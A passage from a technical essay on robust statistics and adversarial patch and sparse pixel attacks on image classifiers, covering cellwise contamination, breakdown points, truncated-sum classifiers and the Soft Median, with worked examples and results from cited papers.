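where X is the clean row, Z contains the corrupt values, and A is a list of zeros and ones with a one for every clean cell. If all entries of A must be equal, the contamination is casewise. If each entry is zero with probability ε, independently of the others, the result is the basic model of cellwise contamination. Apart from the names of the symbols, this is the formula for a patched image, x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ z. The difference is in the mask, which comes from independent coin tosses in one case and from an attacker's choice of a block in the other.

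Under independent contamination, few rows escape. A cell is clean with probability 1 − ε, so all d cells of a row are clean with probability (1 − ε)^d, and the probability that a row has at least one bad cell is

1 − (1 − ε)^d.

| Columns (d) | 1% bad cells | 2% bad cells | 5% bad cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 13% | 25% | 51% |
| 70 | 51% | 76% | 97% |
| 300 | 95% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The percentages in the table are the expected shares of rows with a bad cell. For images with 150,528 columns, one bad cell in 217,000 is enough to corrupt half the rows. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2023), in *Challenges of cellwise outliers*, recall that statisticians in Zürich discussed this formula as an open problem in the early 1980s, long before anyone published a model of it.

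### Why a few bad cells per row defeat casewise methods

Many robust estimators for vectors have a casewise breakdown point near one half. They rely on a majority of rows that fit together and give the rest less weight. When most rows have a bad cell, no such majority exists. Discarding the bad rows would also throw away nearly all the good data, since a row with one bad cell out of 70 is about 99% clean.

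The problem is more basic than the choice of weights. Statisticians often require an estimator to be equivariant under rotations as well as shifts, so that rotating all the data rotates the estimate. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw give an example with four variables whose clean values are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A rotation can turn the row (10, 0, 0, 0) into (5, 5, 5, 5), so a rotation-equivariant method has to treat the two rows as equally strange, even though the first has one bad cell and the second has four.

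Rotations and other linear transformations replace each column with a weighted sum of columns, and a sum is corrupt if any of its terms is. Alqallaf and colleagues call this the propagation of outliers. In one of their examples, two columns are independently contaminated at a rate of 30% each. After a transformation that mixes the columns, only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the entries in each new column are clean in expectation, so the medians of the new columns no longer describe the clean data. In another, they generated 100 rows with 15 columns and contaminated 15% of the cells in each column, which gives any row a 91% chance of containing a bad cell. Three well-known estimators with high casewise breakdown points failed, while the median of each column hardly moved.

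A geometric argument of Raymaekers and Rousseeuw turns this into a theorem, and a table with four rows and four columns is enough to follow it. Let all 16 entries be zero. The adversary now changes one cell in each row to c, using a different column each time:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | c | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | c | 0 |
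| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | c |

The entries of every row now sum to c, so all four points lie on one hyperplane, and reflecting them in it leaves them all in place. An estimator that is equivariant under shifts, rotations and reflections must therefore give a point that the reflection also leaves in place, so the estimate lies on the hyperplane. The adversary can make c as large as it likes, which moves the hyperplane and the estimate arbitrarily far from the origin. The median of each column is still zero, because only one of its four entries is bad.

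In general, with n rows and d columns, the adversary needs to change at most n/d cells per column, rounded up. The cellwise breakdown point of any such estimator is therefore at most about 1/d, even if its casewise breakdown point is near one half. Estimating each column separately avoids the problem but gives up rotation equivariance. Hubert and colleagues conclude that cellwise robustness and rotation equivariance cannot be reconciled.

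Bad cells can corrupt many rows even when they are not placed at random. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw simulated a time series of 1,000 values, each depending on the previous three, and then replaced every seventh value with 10. To estimate the dependence, one makes a table in which each row contains a value and its three predecessors. Each value appears in up to four rows, so 14% bad values corrupt 57% of the rows. If the same share of cells had been bad independently of one another, only about 46% of the rows would have been affected, because some rows would have contained more than one bad value. The true coefficients were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. A regression method with high casewise robustness estimated 0.73, 0.02 and 0.01, while a cellwise method estimated 0.52, 0.21 and 0.17.

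### A patch as a block of dependent cells

A patch in every image is an extreme case of this problem. Every row (image) is corrupt, although only about 2% of the cells (pixels) are. Casewise guarantees don't apply because they need a majority of clean rows. Cellwise methods measure contamination by cell, which is more appropriate here, but their usual assumptions fit a patch badly.

Raymaekers and Rousseeuw limit the number of corrupt cells in each column. If an attacker puts a 32-by-32-pixel patch at a random position in each 224-by-224 image, a pixel in the middle is corrupt in about 2.7% of the images and a pixel in the corner almost never. The median of each column over many images would then be nearly unaffected. If the patch is always in the same place, the columns there are corrupt in every row, and no estimator can recover them without using other columns. Liu and colleagues similarly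 distinguish an adversary who may corrupt a fraction ρ of each column from a stronger one who may corrupt a fraction α of the whole table, distributed in any way. A fixed patch needs an α of only 2% because it covers a small part of each image, but since it corrupts every cell in the columns it covers, ρ would have to be 100%.

Liu and colleagues observe that a corrupt coordinate can be repaired if it has identical copies among the clean ones, in which case the corruption does no harm. They prove that for normal data with linear dependencies between the columns, the best achievable error shrinks as the adversary has to remove more coordinates to erase a piece of information. Photographs contain many near-copies because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, but a patch covers the neighbours too. The middle of a 32-pixel square is about 16 pixels from the nearest clean pixel, whereas a bad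 pixel nearly always has clean neighbours when each pixel is corrupted independently with probability 2%.

Contiguity also conflicts with how the models assign probability. Alqallaf and colleagues allow some dependence between cells, but in the models they analyse, the probability of a pattern depends only on how many cells are bad. For a patch, the probability depends almost entirely on which cells are bad. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw themselves call the independence assumption rather strong, and suggest letting the corrupt values depend on which cells are bad and on the distribution of the clean data. They would still not let the corrupt values depend on the clean values in the same row, whereas a patch attacker may design the patch for one photograph and place it on the object.

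The mismatch affects detection too. Leung, Zhang and Zamar (2018), in *Robust regression estimation and inference in the presence of cellwise and casewise contamination*, look for extreme values in each column, delete them, and then apply a casewise method to what is left. This would find few of the pixels in a patch, since every value between 0 and 1 is normal for a pixel. A bad cell may be unusual only in combination with others. Centofanti and colleagues give the example of a child whose weight is unremarkable on its own but doesn't fit the child's age and height.

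Hubert and colleagues describe a method that does use such combinations, applied to a video of a man walking his dog. The camera is fixed, each of the 54 frames is a row, and the cells are the pixels' colour values. The method flags the man as outlying because almost everything else stays the same from frame to frame. A sticker on a background wall would also stay the same, so it would count as part of the normal scene, much as it did for Jiang's monitors.

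Most of these methods estimate properties of a population, such as a typical image, but a defender wants the label of one particular image. The new classifier of Centofanti and colleagues comes closer. For each class, it flags cells of the new point that don't fit the class, given the remaining cells, until the rest looks normal. It then penalises the class for every flagged cell and for how far the cell's value lies from what the class predicts. In their three-class example, a point fits its true class once one coordinate is flagged, while the wrong class requires flagging two. Ideally, a patched photograph of a dog could be classified in the same way, because the label "dog" requires discounting only 2% of the image, while "toaster" requires discounting most of the rest.

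The classifier's penalties come from a model in which cells are corrupted independently. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 cells, three for each pixel. If each had a 2% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all of them were would be about 10⁻⁵²¹⁹. An attacker can corrupt them all just by choosing one of 37,249 positions for the patch. The method also uses a likelihood rather than a worst-case bound, so it doesn't certify any label.

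Still, of the four samples, only the cells of a single image fit the defender's question, which is how much of the evidence for this label an attacker controls. For this sample, the first premise fails for Huber's mixture, because the cells are not independent draws, but it holds for the finite-sample breakdown point. The breakdown point can count pixels, as in a sparse attack, or local features. The 2% is a fraction of the pixels.

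## Bounded pixels, bounded scores and finite labels

Under the classical definition, an estimate breaks down when contamination can shift it without limit. This is impossible for pixel values between 0 and 1 and for labels from a finite list, so nearly every rule for images counts as perfectly robust, including rules that give the wrong label when a small sticker is added. The second premise of the transfer argument, that the label is right as long as the aggregated estimate has not broken down, therefore fails under this definition.

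### A mean that never breaks down

The average brightness of a grey image is the mean of n pixel values, each between 0 and 1. If an attacker replaces k of them, each replacement changes the sum by at most 1, so the mean moves by at most k/n, which is the corrupt fraction ε. A patch on 2% of the image therefore moves the average brightness by at most 0.02. Even replacing every pixel moves it by at most 1, never infinitely far, so the mean has a breakdown point of 1 here. On unbounded data, the mean is the standard example of an estimator that one bad value can move arbitrarily far.

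The median also has a breakdown point of 1 on such data, but changing a few pixels can move it much further than the mean. If 51% of the pixels are black (0) and 49% are white (1), the median is 0. Turning slightly more than 1% of the pixels from black to white moves the median to 1, while the mean moves by about 0.01.

The scores that a network computes from pixels are also bounded, because a continuous function of numbers between 0 and 1 has a largest and a smallest value. The mean of the local scores therefore can't break down in the formal sense either. But the range of a score can be very large. Suppose each of 100 parts of an image gives "dog" a lead of 5 over "toaster", and a patch can change the lead in one part to −500. The mean lead then falls from 5 to −0.05, and the label changes. The patches of Karmon and colleagues succeeded on 78.9% of images even with pixel values kept in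 the valid range, so bounding the pixels gives little protection by itself.

### Why a breakdown point of 1 is cheap

Clipping can give any estimator T of an unbounded quantity a breakdown point of 1. In a comment on Davies and Gather's paper, Xuming He (2005) describes a method that reports T when it lies between −n and n, where n is the sample size, and otherwise reports the nearer limit. The result can never be infinite. He considers this mathematically legitimate but contrary to the spirit of the breakdown point. Davies and Gather themselves apply the method to the least-squares slope of a line through the origin. The clipped slope still converges to the true slope as n grows, because the limits eventually pass it. Clipping to a range known in advance, such as 0 to 1, also gives a breakdown point of 1. This is a sensible use of the known range, but the breakdown point then provides no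 information about the estimator's quality.

Requiring shift equivariance excludes clipped estimators, which stop following the data once the data move past the limit. Among the remaining estimators, no breakdown point exceeds about one half, so it is informative to compare the mean's 1/n with the median's one half. The same comparison isn't possible for pixels, because they can't be shifted freely: adding 0.5 to a pixel of 0.8 gives a value that no image can contain.

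Davies and Gather's example of logistic regression is closer to a classifier. The model gives the probability that an input x belongs to class 1 rather than class 0 as

P(Y = 1 | x) = exp(θ₀ + xᵀθ) / (1 + exp(θ₀ + xᵀθ)),

and the task is to estimate θ₀ and θ from n labelled examples. A reasonable estimator should respect two symmetries. Swapping the names of the classes should reverse the signs of the estimates, and rescaling or shifting the input variables should change the estimates to match. The estimator that always returns zero satisfies both requirements and has a breakdown point of 1. As a classifier, it assigns every input a probability of one half, which amounts to tossing a coin. The proof of the one-half ceiling needs a transformation that moves every possible estimate arbitrarily far when repeated, and logistic regression has none, because zero stays at zero under all of its symmetries.

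A serious estimator for the same model has almost the same breakdown point. Davies and Gather add a small penalty that keeps the coefficients finite, which gives a breakdown point of 1 − k/n for typical data with n examples and k input variables. With 100 examples and three variables, an adversary would have to replace 97 of the examples to break the estimator. Davies and Gather say they know of no case where anyone has shown, without appealing to equivariance, that reasonable estimators must have breakdown points below 1.

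### Breakdown as a loss of information

In another comment on the same paper, Marc Genton and André Lucas (2005) propose revising the definition of breakdown so that an estimator has broken down when the remaining clean data no longer affect the estimate, whatever its value.

Their main example is a series in which each value depends on the one before:

Yₜ = θYₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

where θ lies between −1 and 1 and eₜ is normal noise. Least squares estimates θ by dividing the sum of the products YₜYₜ₋₁ by the sum of the squares Yₜ₋₁². If one value in the middle of the series is a huge number ζ, it appears in two of the products, so the numerator grows in proportion to ζ. The denominator contains ζ² and grows much faster. The estimate therefore goes to 0, the centre of its range, and a definition that looks for runaway estimates misses the failure.

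Genton and Lucas give θ / (1 + p(1 − θ²)ζ²) as the limit of the estimate for long series in which a share p of the values has ζ added or subtracted at random. With 5% outliers of size 100, the estimate is about 0.004 for a series with a true θ of 0.8 and about 0.001 for one with a true θ of 0.5, so the two series are almost indistinguishable by their estimates.

The formal definition fixes the outliers, lets the clean data vary over all samples under consideration, and collects the resulting estimates. Breakdown occurs when some choice of outliers shrinks this set until its overlap with the set of possible uncontaminated estimates has length zero. Under this definition, the clipped slope breaks down with one outlier, because that outlier can force it to n or −n whatever the other data are. A constant estimator has broken down even without outliers. Least median of squares and the median of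 the ratios Yₜ/Yₜ₋₁ both have breakdown points of 50% in simple regression, but in the series the definition gives 22.1% for the first and 50% for the second.

Under the revised definition, a classifier that always answers "toaster" no longer counts as robust, but the mean of the pixels still has a breakdown point of 1. If an attacker sets k of the n pixels to 1, the other pixels can still move the mean anywhere between k/n and 1, so the mean depends on them until the attacker controls every pixel. Oja (2005) proposes a related definition and finds the same breakdown point for the mean when the data are only required to be non-negative.

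*Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (Davies and Gather, 2005) raises several objections to Genton and Lucas's definition of breakdown. Adding a tiny term to the clipped slope (the average of sin x over the data, divided by n) restores its breakdown point to 1, although the estimate hardly changes. Computers also store numbers with finite precision, so every real estimator takes finitely many values. An earlier version of the definition treats an estimator as broken once only finitely many values remain possible, so every real estimator would fail immediately, as would a classifier with 1,000 labels. Genton and Lucas concede that a finite set of possible answers requires a different way of measuring the overlap, and that their definition doesn't apply to one specific sample. A patch guarantee, however, concerns one specific image.

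Davies and Gather's strongest objection is that the definition ignores the size of the error. They imagine a law that makes German insurers use a life expectancy of 75 for every man. That figure contains no information about an insurer's own customers, but the insurer could tolerate it, whereas a fixed figure of 65 would be ruinous.

A label can also depend on the clean data and still be wrong. Suppose a patch lowers the lead of "dog" by 0.2 in every image. Images with a larger lead keep their label and the others lose it. The label still depends on the clean parts of the image, so the classifier has not broken down in Genton and Lucas's sense, even though the attack succeeds on an image with a lead of 0.1.

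### The smallest change that flips the label

Where breakdown makes no sense, Davies and Gather suggest comparing estimators by their bias, which can be done even when the estimates stay finite. One of their examples is rank correlation, which measures how consistently two quantities rise together on a scale from −1 to 1. They start with 20 points whose rank correlation is −0.332 and move them one at a time. The correlation is 0.278 after three moves, 0.878 after nine, and 1 after fourteen, which an older definition counts as breakdown. Davies and Gather see no breakdown at any stage, because each value suits the points it describes. A median, by contrast, jumps when corrupt values become the majority, as it did from 9 to 903 on the nine scores.

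Now suppose a decision depends only on the sign of the correlation. Moving three of the 20 points reverses the decision, long before the correlation reaches the end of its range. A label similarly depends only on the order of its scores.

What a patch guarantee needs is therefore a count for a particular image. Let f be the classifier, and let x be an image made up of n units, which may be pixels or local features. Define

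k*(x) = min{ k : f(y) ≠ f(x) for some permitted y that differs from x in at most k units }.

The definition does not require any quantity to be infinite. If a patch affects fewer than k*(x) units, the label does not change, so a correct label stays correct.

The limit of one half also applies to any classifier that is not constant, even without equivariance. Suppose f labels a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a toaster differently. An image that takes half its units from each can be reached from either photograph by changing at most n/2 units, rounded up. Its label differs from that of at least one photograph, so k* for that photograph is at most n/2, rounded up.

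Statisticians have asked similar questions about hypothesis tests, which also end in a decision rather than an estimate. *Test Resistance* (Ylvisaker, 1977) defines a test's resistance to acceptance and its resistance to rejection. Ke and Avella Medina extend a later version of this idea, the decision breakdown point that Zhang introduced in 1996. They pair it with m-sensitivity, a finite-sample counterpart of maximum bias that measures how far m contaminated observations can move an estimator in the worst case.

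Definitions of breakdown for classifiers are often about a different problem. One suggestion is that a classification procedure breaks down when its rule becomes no better than a random guess. *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (2021) describes Zhao and colleagues' "angular breakdown point" for linear classifiers, which is the smallest fraction of the training data whose replacement can turn the decision boundary by at least 90 degrees. Both definitions concern corrupt training data and the quality of the whole rule. Even by these definitions, many labels can change before a rule breaks down. For example, if the boundary passes through the origin and inputs are equally likely in every direction, turning the boundary by 60 degrees changes the label of a third of the inputs.

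### Bias against margin on nine parts

With two classes, the label depends on the sign of the lead of "dog" over "toaster". Suppose a classifier divides each image into nine parts, gives each part a lead between −1 and 1, and combines the leads by taking their mean or median. In a close-up of a dog, most parts show some of the animal, and the leads are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. In a photograph of a distant dog on a lawn, they are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The attacker replaces the k largest leads with −1, which lowers both the mean and the median as much as possible. The label changes when the combined lead becomes negative.

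| Parts replaced (k) | Close-up, mean | Close-up, median | Distant dog, mean | Distant dog, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.60 | −0.33 | −0.10 |
| 4 | −0.11 | 0.40 | −0.48 | −0.10 |
| 5 | −0.30 | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

For the close-up, k* is 4 with the mean and 5 with the median. For the distant dog, it is 2 with the mean and 1 with the median, even though the median's breakdown point on unbounded data is 5/9. A single replacement moves the median to −0.10, which makes the label wrong. That value is one of the original leads, so the estimate is still within the range of the clean data. This is a counterexample to the second premise.

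The premise holds if it is changed to say that the label stays the same whenever the largest fall the attacker can cause is smaller than the margin. Replacing one lead lowers the mean by at most 2/n, so replacing k leads doesn't change the mean's label as long as k is below n/2 times the margin. This limit is 3.15 for the close-up and 1.35 for the distant dog, which agrees with the table. For the median, the largest fall depends on how the clean leads are spaced just below the middle. With more than two classes, the margin over each rival must exceed the largest fall the attacker can cause in the lead over that rival.

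If these two photographs were the whole test set, the better rule would depend on the size of the patch. When the patch can affect one part, the mean keeps both labels and the median keeps one. When it can affect four parts, the median still keeps the close-up's label, but the mean loses both. Certified defences bound the fall in different ways, but their certified accuracy always depends on how the margins are distributed over real images.

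### A layer with the best breakdown point

The Soft Median, a robust aggregation rule for graph neural networks, shows the same gap in a working system. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Each layer computes a node's new features by aggregating those of its neighbours, so an attacker can change the result by adding or deleting links. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler and colleagues replace the usual weighted sum with a weighted mean whose weights fall exponentially with distance from the median of each feature. A temperature T controls how fast they fall. The rule selects the neighbour nearest the median as T approaches 0 and approaches the ordinary mean as T grows.

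Geisler and colleagues prove that the breakdown point is ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n for every finite T, including temperatures at which the rule is almost a mean. With T = 1,000 and the nine scores 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9, replacing the 3 with 1,000 moves the Soft Median from 6 to about 50. Replacing the 3 with a million moves the Soft Median only to about 6.4, because a value that far away gets practically no weight. The worst shift is finite, as the theorem requires, but it grows in proportion to T. Geisler and colleagues choose T by searching for a value that works well, and in one experiment they use 0.2.

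That experiment measured how far an attack moved the features inside the network. With the Soft Median, the shift was about 20% smaller than with the ordinary weighted sum, a modest gain for a rule with the highest possible breakdown point. The attacker could link nodes only to other existing nodes, whose features are finite, so the shift had to be finite with either rule.

The effect on labels was larger, but the protection was far from complete. On Cora ML, a graph of about 2,800 nodes, the number of links the attacker could change was capped at 10% of the total. The strongest attack on the best Soft Median network lowered its accuracy from 82.1% to 76.9%, while the same kind of attack lowered a standard network's accuracy from 82.7% to 66.2%. The attacks targeted the standard network and were reused on the others, so attacks fitted to the Soft Median might do more damage.

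Geisler and colleagues also attacked single nodes, which is closer to a patch on a single image. On a graph of 111 million nodes, with a budget equal to a quarter of the target's own links, the attacker changed the label about 90% of the time without the defence and about 30% with it. Some of these successes may have involved a corrupt majority among the inputs to the Soft Median, because the budget counts links and the network aggregates over a wider neighbourhood. Even a corrupt minority can change the label if the node's margin is small. Geisler and colleagues state that the breakdown point does not prove adversarial robustness.

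## Pixels as the data: classification under sparse attacks

The third premise of the transfer argument requires an aggregation rule that still classifies well when a fixed fraction of the parts is corrupted. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021) study a simple case where the parts are pixels, with two classes of normally distributed images under sparse attacks, in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*. In this model, the number of changed pixels that even the best possible rule can tolerate grows only with the square root of the total number of pixels. The tolerable fraction therefore tends to zero as images get larger, so the premise fails in this model.

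### Two classes and k free pixels

An image x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, x is normal with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ, so the classes are two clouds of the same shape centred at μ and −μ. The attacker sees the image and its label and replaces up to k coordinates with any real numbers. The robust error of a classifier f is the probability that at least one permitted change leads to a wrong label:

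R(f, k) = P( f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ that differs from x in at most k coordinates ).

For k = 0 this is the ordinary error rate.

If Σ is diagonal, the coordinates are independent given the label. Coordinate i has strength νᵢ = μᵢ/σᵢ, the distance of its class mean from zero in standard deviations. Without an attacker, the best classifier takes the sign of the weighted sum of the coordinates, with weights wᵢ = μᵢ/σᵢ². Its error is Φ(−‖ν‖), where ‖ν‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared strengths. Delgosha and colleagues set ‖ν‖ to 1, so the unavoidable error is 15.9%.

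A grey image of 224 by 224 pixels has dimension d = 50,176. Suppose each pixel has unit variance and a mean of plus or minus 1/√d, or 1/224, depending on the class. Guessing the class from the sign of a single pixel is barely better than chance, at 50.18% accuracy. Using all the pixels together gives 84.1% accuracy.

An attacker can defeat this classifier, and every other linear one, by changing one pixel. As in the discriminant analysis of Centofanti and colleagues, a large enough change to a pixel with a nonzero weight produces whichever label the attacker wants. Delgosha and colleagues give the robust error of a linear classifier as 1/2 for any k of at least 1. By their own definition, however, the error is 1 if any weight is nonzero, because the attacker knows the right label and can always produce the other one. The lowest error a linear classifier can reach is 1/2, which it gets by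 ignoring the image and always giving the same answer.

### Dropping the largest and smallest products

Delgosha and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a truncated inner product. Compute the d products wᵢxᵢ, sort them into s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_d, and add up all but the k largest and the k smallest:

⟨w, x⟩ₖ = sₖ₊₁ + … + s_{d−k}.

Up to a constant factor, this is a trimmed mean of the products. The label is its sign. A lemma bounds how far the attacked truncated sum can lie from the ordinary sum of the clean image:

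|⟨w, x′⟩ₖ − ⟨w, x⟩| ≤ 8k · max |wᵢxᵢ|.

The proof is by counting. Let M be the largest absolute value of any product in the clean image. The attacker must have changed any product that exceeds M in absolute value in the attacked image. There are at most k of these, so truncation removes them all and leaves only products of absolute value at most M. Truncating the clean sum removes 2k products, which changes it by at most 2kM. The attack can then remove up to 2k clean products from the truncated sum, add up to 2k others, and change up to k that remain. Each removal or addition changes the sum by at most M, and each change to a remaining product by at most 2M. This adds at most 6kM, for a total of at most 8kM.

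A later paper, *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2024), gives the exact range of the attacked sum when no weight is zero. To minimize the sum, the attacker makes the k largest products hugely negative. Truncation removes these and the k largest of the remaining products, so the minimum is the sum of the d − 2k smallest clean products. The maximum is the sum of the d − 2k largest. The constant 8 in the lemma can therefore be lowered to 2.

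The exact range also gives a certificate for a single image: the label is safe if both sums have the same sign. The nine leads of the distant dog are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and four times −0.1. If an attacker changes one of them to any value, the truncated sum still gives the right label, because the seven smallest leads add up to 0.9. The same attack can flip the label under the mean or the median. With two changed leads, the five smallest add up to −0.3, so the certificate fails.

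### Informative pixels that do harm

Truncation alone isn't always the best rule. Suppose that one pixel carries half of the total squared strength, so ν₁ is about 0.71, and very many weak pixels share the rest. The attacker may change one pixel. If the strong pixel favours the right class, its product is the largest, and the attack makes truncation remove it. If it favours the wrong class, the attacker leaves it alone and it counts in full. Truncation's robust error is therefore about 29%. A classifier that doesn't use the strong pixel has an error of 24%, and no classifier can do better, since the attacker can always overwrite that pixel with noise.

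Delgosha and colleagues call this deliberate discarding filtration, and their classifier FilTrun combines it with truncation. For independent coordinates, if F is the set of coordinates that the classifier keeps, its robust error is at most

1/√(2 ln d) + Φ( −‖ν_F‖ + 16k √(2 ln d) · max|ν_F| / ‖ν_F‖ ).

The first term bounds the probability that some clean coordinate is extremely large, and the part with k comes from the lemma. Discarding strong coordinates raises the error by lowering ‖ν_F‖, but it also limits the damage from an attack by lowering the largest remaining strength. The best F balances these two effects.

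The formula is useful mainly for very large d. For the 50,176-pixel image, it bounds the robust error at 47% with one changed pixel, but with two the bound is no better than chance.

For the lower bound, Delgosha and colleagues construct an attack that makes a chosen set of coordinates independent of the label, so a classifier can use only the others. For diagonal covariance, the two bounds agree up to logarithmic factors. If the strongest coordinates carry a share c² of the total squared strength, the attacker needs a budget of roughly the sum of their absolute strengths to erase them, and the best possible error is then about Φ(−√(1 − c²)).

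How the error grows with the budget depends on how the strength is distributed across coordinates. When all coordinates are equally strong, the error jumps from 15.9% to 50% around k = √d. In another of the paper's examples, the coordinates are divided into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each block carries the same share of the squared strength. The error then rises gradually, and an attacker who can change about d^(1/4) coordinates raises it to 24%.

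### About 90 pixels out of 50,176

For equally strong pixels, total-variation distance gives the cost of erasing the label directly. Let P and Q be the distributions of one pixel in the two classes, normal with unit variance and means 1/√d and −1/√d. The event on which they differ most is that the pixel is positive, so their total-variation distance is

Φ(1/√d) − Φ(−1/√d) ≈ 0.8/√d.

The attacker can give pixels from both classes the same distribution, the mixture M = (P + Q)/2, which lies at a distance of only 0.4/√d from each of P and Q. Suppose the label is +1. The attacker keeps every negative pixel and keeps a positive pixel with value t with probability (1 + e^(−2t/√d))/2, which is the density of M at t divided by that of P. The attacker replaces each remaining pixel with a negative value, drawn with density proportional to the density of M minus that of P. Each pixel then has distribution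 M. For the label −1, the attacker does the same with the signs reversed.

After the attack, an image from either class consists of d independent draws from M, so it contains no information about the label and every classifier can only guess. The attacker changes each pixel with probability 0.4/√d, or 0.4√d pixels per image on average. For d = 50,176 that is about 90 pixels, or 0.18% of the image. The standard deviation across images is about 9 pixels, so the attack stays within a hard limit of 120 pixels on about 999 images in 1,000.

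No attack can erase the label completely with fewer changes on average, because each pixel's new distribution must be the same for both classes, and its distances from P and Q must add up to at least 0.8/√d.

The result agrees with the jump that Delgosha and colleagues found. Their own attack keeps the part that P and Q have in common and replaces everything else with random values between −1 and 1. This changes about 0.8√d pixels, or 179 here. Their theorem allows √d ln d, or about 2,400, because it uses a crude inequality to bound the random number of changes. Conversely, they prove that truncation neutralises the attack as d grows, provided k grows more slowly than √(d/ln d). Both results put the threshold at √d, apart from logarithmic factors.

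The median of the pixels shows how little a high breakdown point helps. A classifier that uses the sign of the median has an error of 21% without an attack, somewhat worse than one that uses the mean. The attacker's best strategy is to move k values from above the median to below it. In the table, the truncated sum drops k products at each end. The errors are normal approximations for the image of 50,176 pixels.

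| Changed pixels (k) | Mean | Truncated sum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% | 21% |
| 10 | 100% | 25% | 24% |
| 30 | 100% | 46% | 30% |
| 60 | 100% | 75% | 40% |
| 90 | 100% | 92% | 50% |

The truncated sum becomes worse than guessing at about 34 changed pixels and the median at about 90, where the attacker can erase the label altogether. Yet breaking the median in the classical sense takes about 25,000 changes. Ninety changes shift the median by only 1/224 of a standard deviation, as the maximum-bias formula for total-variation contamination predicts. That shift is negligible for most statistical purposes, but here it equals the distance between a class mean and the decision boundary.

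The fraction 0.18% is also the amount by which a guess from one pixel beats a coin toss (50.18% against 50%). For any two classes whose pixels are independent and identically distributed within each class, the share of pixels an attacker must change to erase the label equals the advantage that one pixel gives over a coin toss. As d grows with the clean error held at 15.9%, each pixel provides less evidence and the share falls, from 1.4% for an image of 28 by 28 pixels to 0.04% for one with a million.

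When the classes are better separated, an attacker must change a larger share of the pixels to erase the label, but the share grows slowly. If the clean error is 0.1% instead of 15.9%, the attacker must change about 276 pixels of the 224-by-224 image, or 0.55%. Raising the share to 2% would require classes so far apart that the clean error was about 10⁻²⁹. The tolerated fraction can therefore stay fixed in principle as the image grows, but only if the evidence per pixel stays constant.

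Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022), in *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, prove that the threshold remains √d for a large family of smooth noise distributions, not just the Gaussian, as long as the noise is independent across coordinates. Their classifier truncates the sum of log-likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly each value favours one class. Their attack uses a maximal coupling, a way of drawing one value from each class so that the two values coincide as often as possible. If they coincide, the attacker leaves the pixel unchanged, and otherwise sets it to 0.

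The attacks that erase the label don't need extreme values. Limiting pixels to a valid range would stop the attack on linear classifiers that relies on one enormous value, but not an attack that replaces ordinary values with other ordinary ones.

### Truncation inside neural networks

Finding the best set of coordinates to discard takes a lot of computation. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) avoids this search by optimising the weights of a truncated classifier directly, since a weight of zero discards a coordinate. The paper proves that, for independent normal coordinates, the number of altered coordinates this classifier tolerates grows asymptotically as the same power of d as for the best possible classifier.

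Beliaev and colleagues then build the same operation into neural networks. Each unit in the first layer normally computes an inner product of its weights with the image. They replace this with a truncated inner product, which leaves the ten largest and ten smallest terms out of the sum. They train the network on both clean and attacked images. For MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), they use a network of five fully connected layers. For CIFAR (colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels), they use the convolutional network VGG-19 with a version of truncation that no theorem covers.

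The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly, first without an attack and then under a random search with 5,000 queries per image. The attack could use values up to 100 times beyond the normal range.

| Network | Clean | 3 changed pixels | 8 changed pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.7% | 93.0% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR, ordinary | 87.7% | 39.7% | 26.4% |
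| CIFAR, truncated | 87.3% | 67.8% | 53.1% |

The ordinary networks had the same training on attacked images, so truncation accounts for the difference, and it barely reduced clean accuracy. But the figures are not certificates. With eight changed pixels, the truncated MNIST network's accuracy fell from 85.9% after 300 queries to 58.8% after 5,000, so a longer search would probably have lowered it further. The lemma limits the change in each first-layer unit, but later layers can amplify many small changes into a different label.

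Much of the benefit of truncation comes from blocking values that no valid image contains. Beliaev and colleagues also measured how many pixels a different attack had to change in the median MNIST image. With the extended range, the attack had to change 1 pixel for the ordinary network and 17 for the truncated one. With the normal range, which allows only valid pixel values, it had to change 13 and 21, so truncation still helped, but far less.

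Later networks withstand some sparse attacks without truncation, at least when the pixel values stay within the valid range. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) compares networks on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size as CIFAR but 100 classes. The most robust network classified 63.8% of clean images correctly, and 55.3% when a combination of strong attacks could change ten pixels.

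Such figures depend heavily on the attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces a stronger sparse attack and tests it on CIFAR-10 networks by changing 20 pixels, about 2% of each image. One network, trained against an earlier gradient-based attack, was at least 80% accurate under that attack but 58.0% accurate under the new one. The accuracy of nine other networks, trained to resist small changes to all the pixels, fell to between 3.1% and 11.8%.

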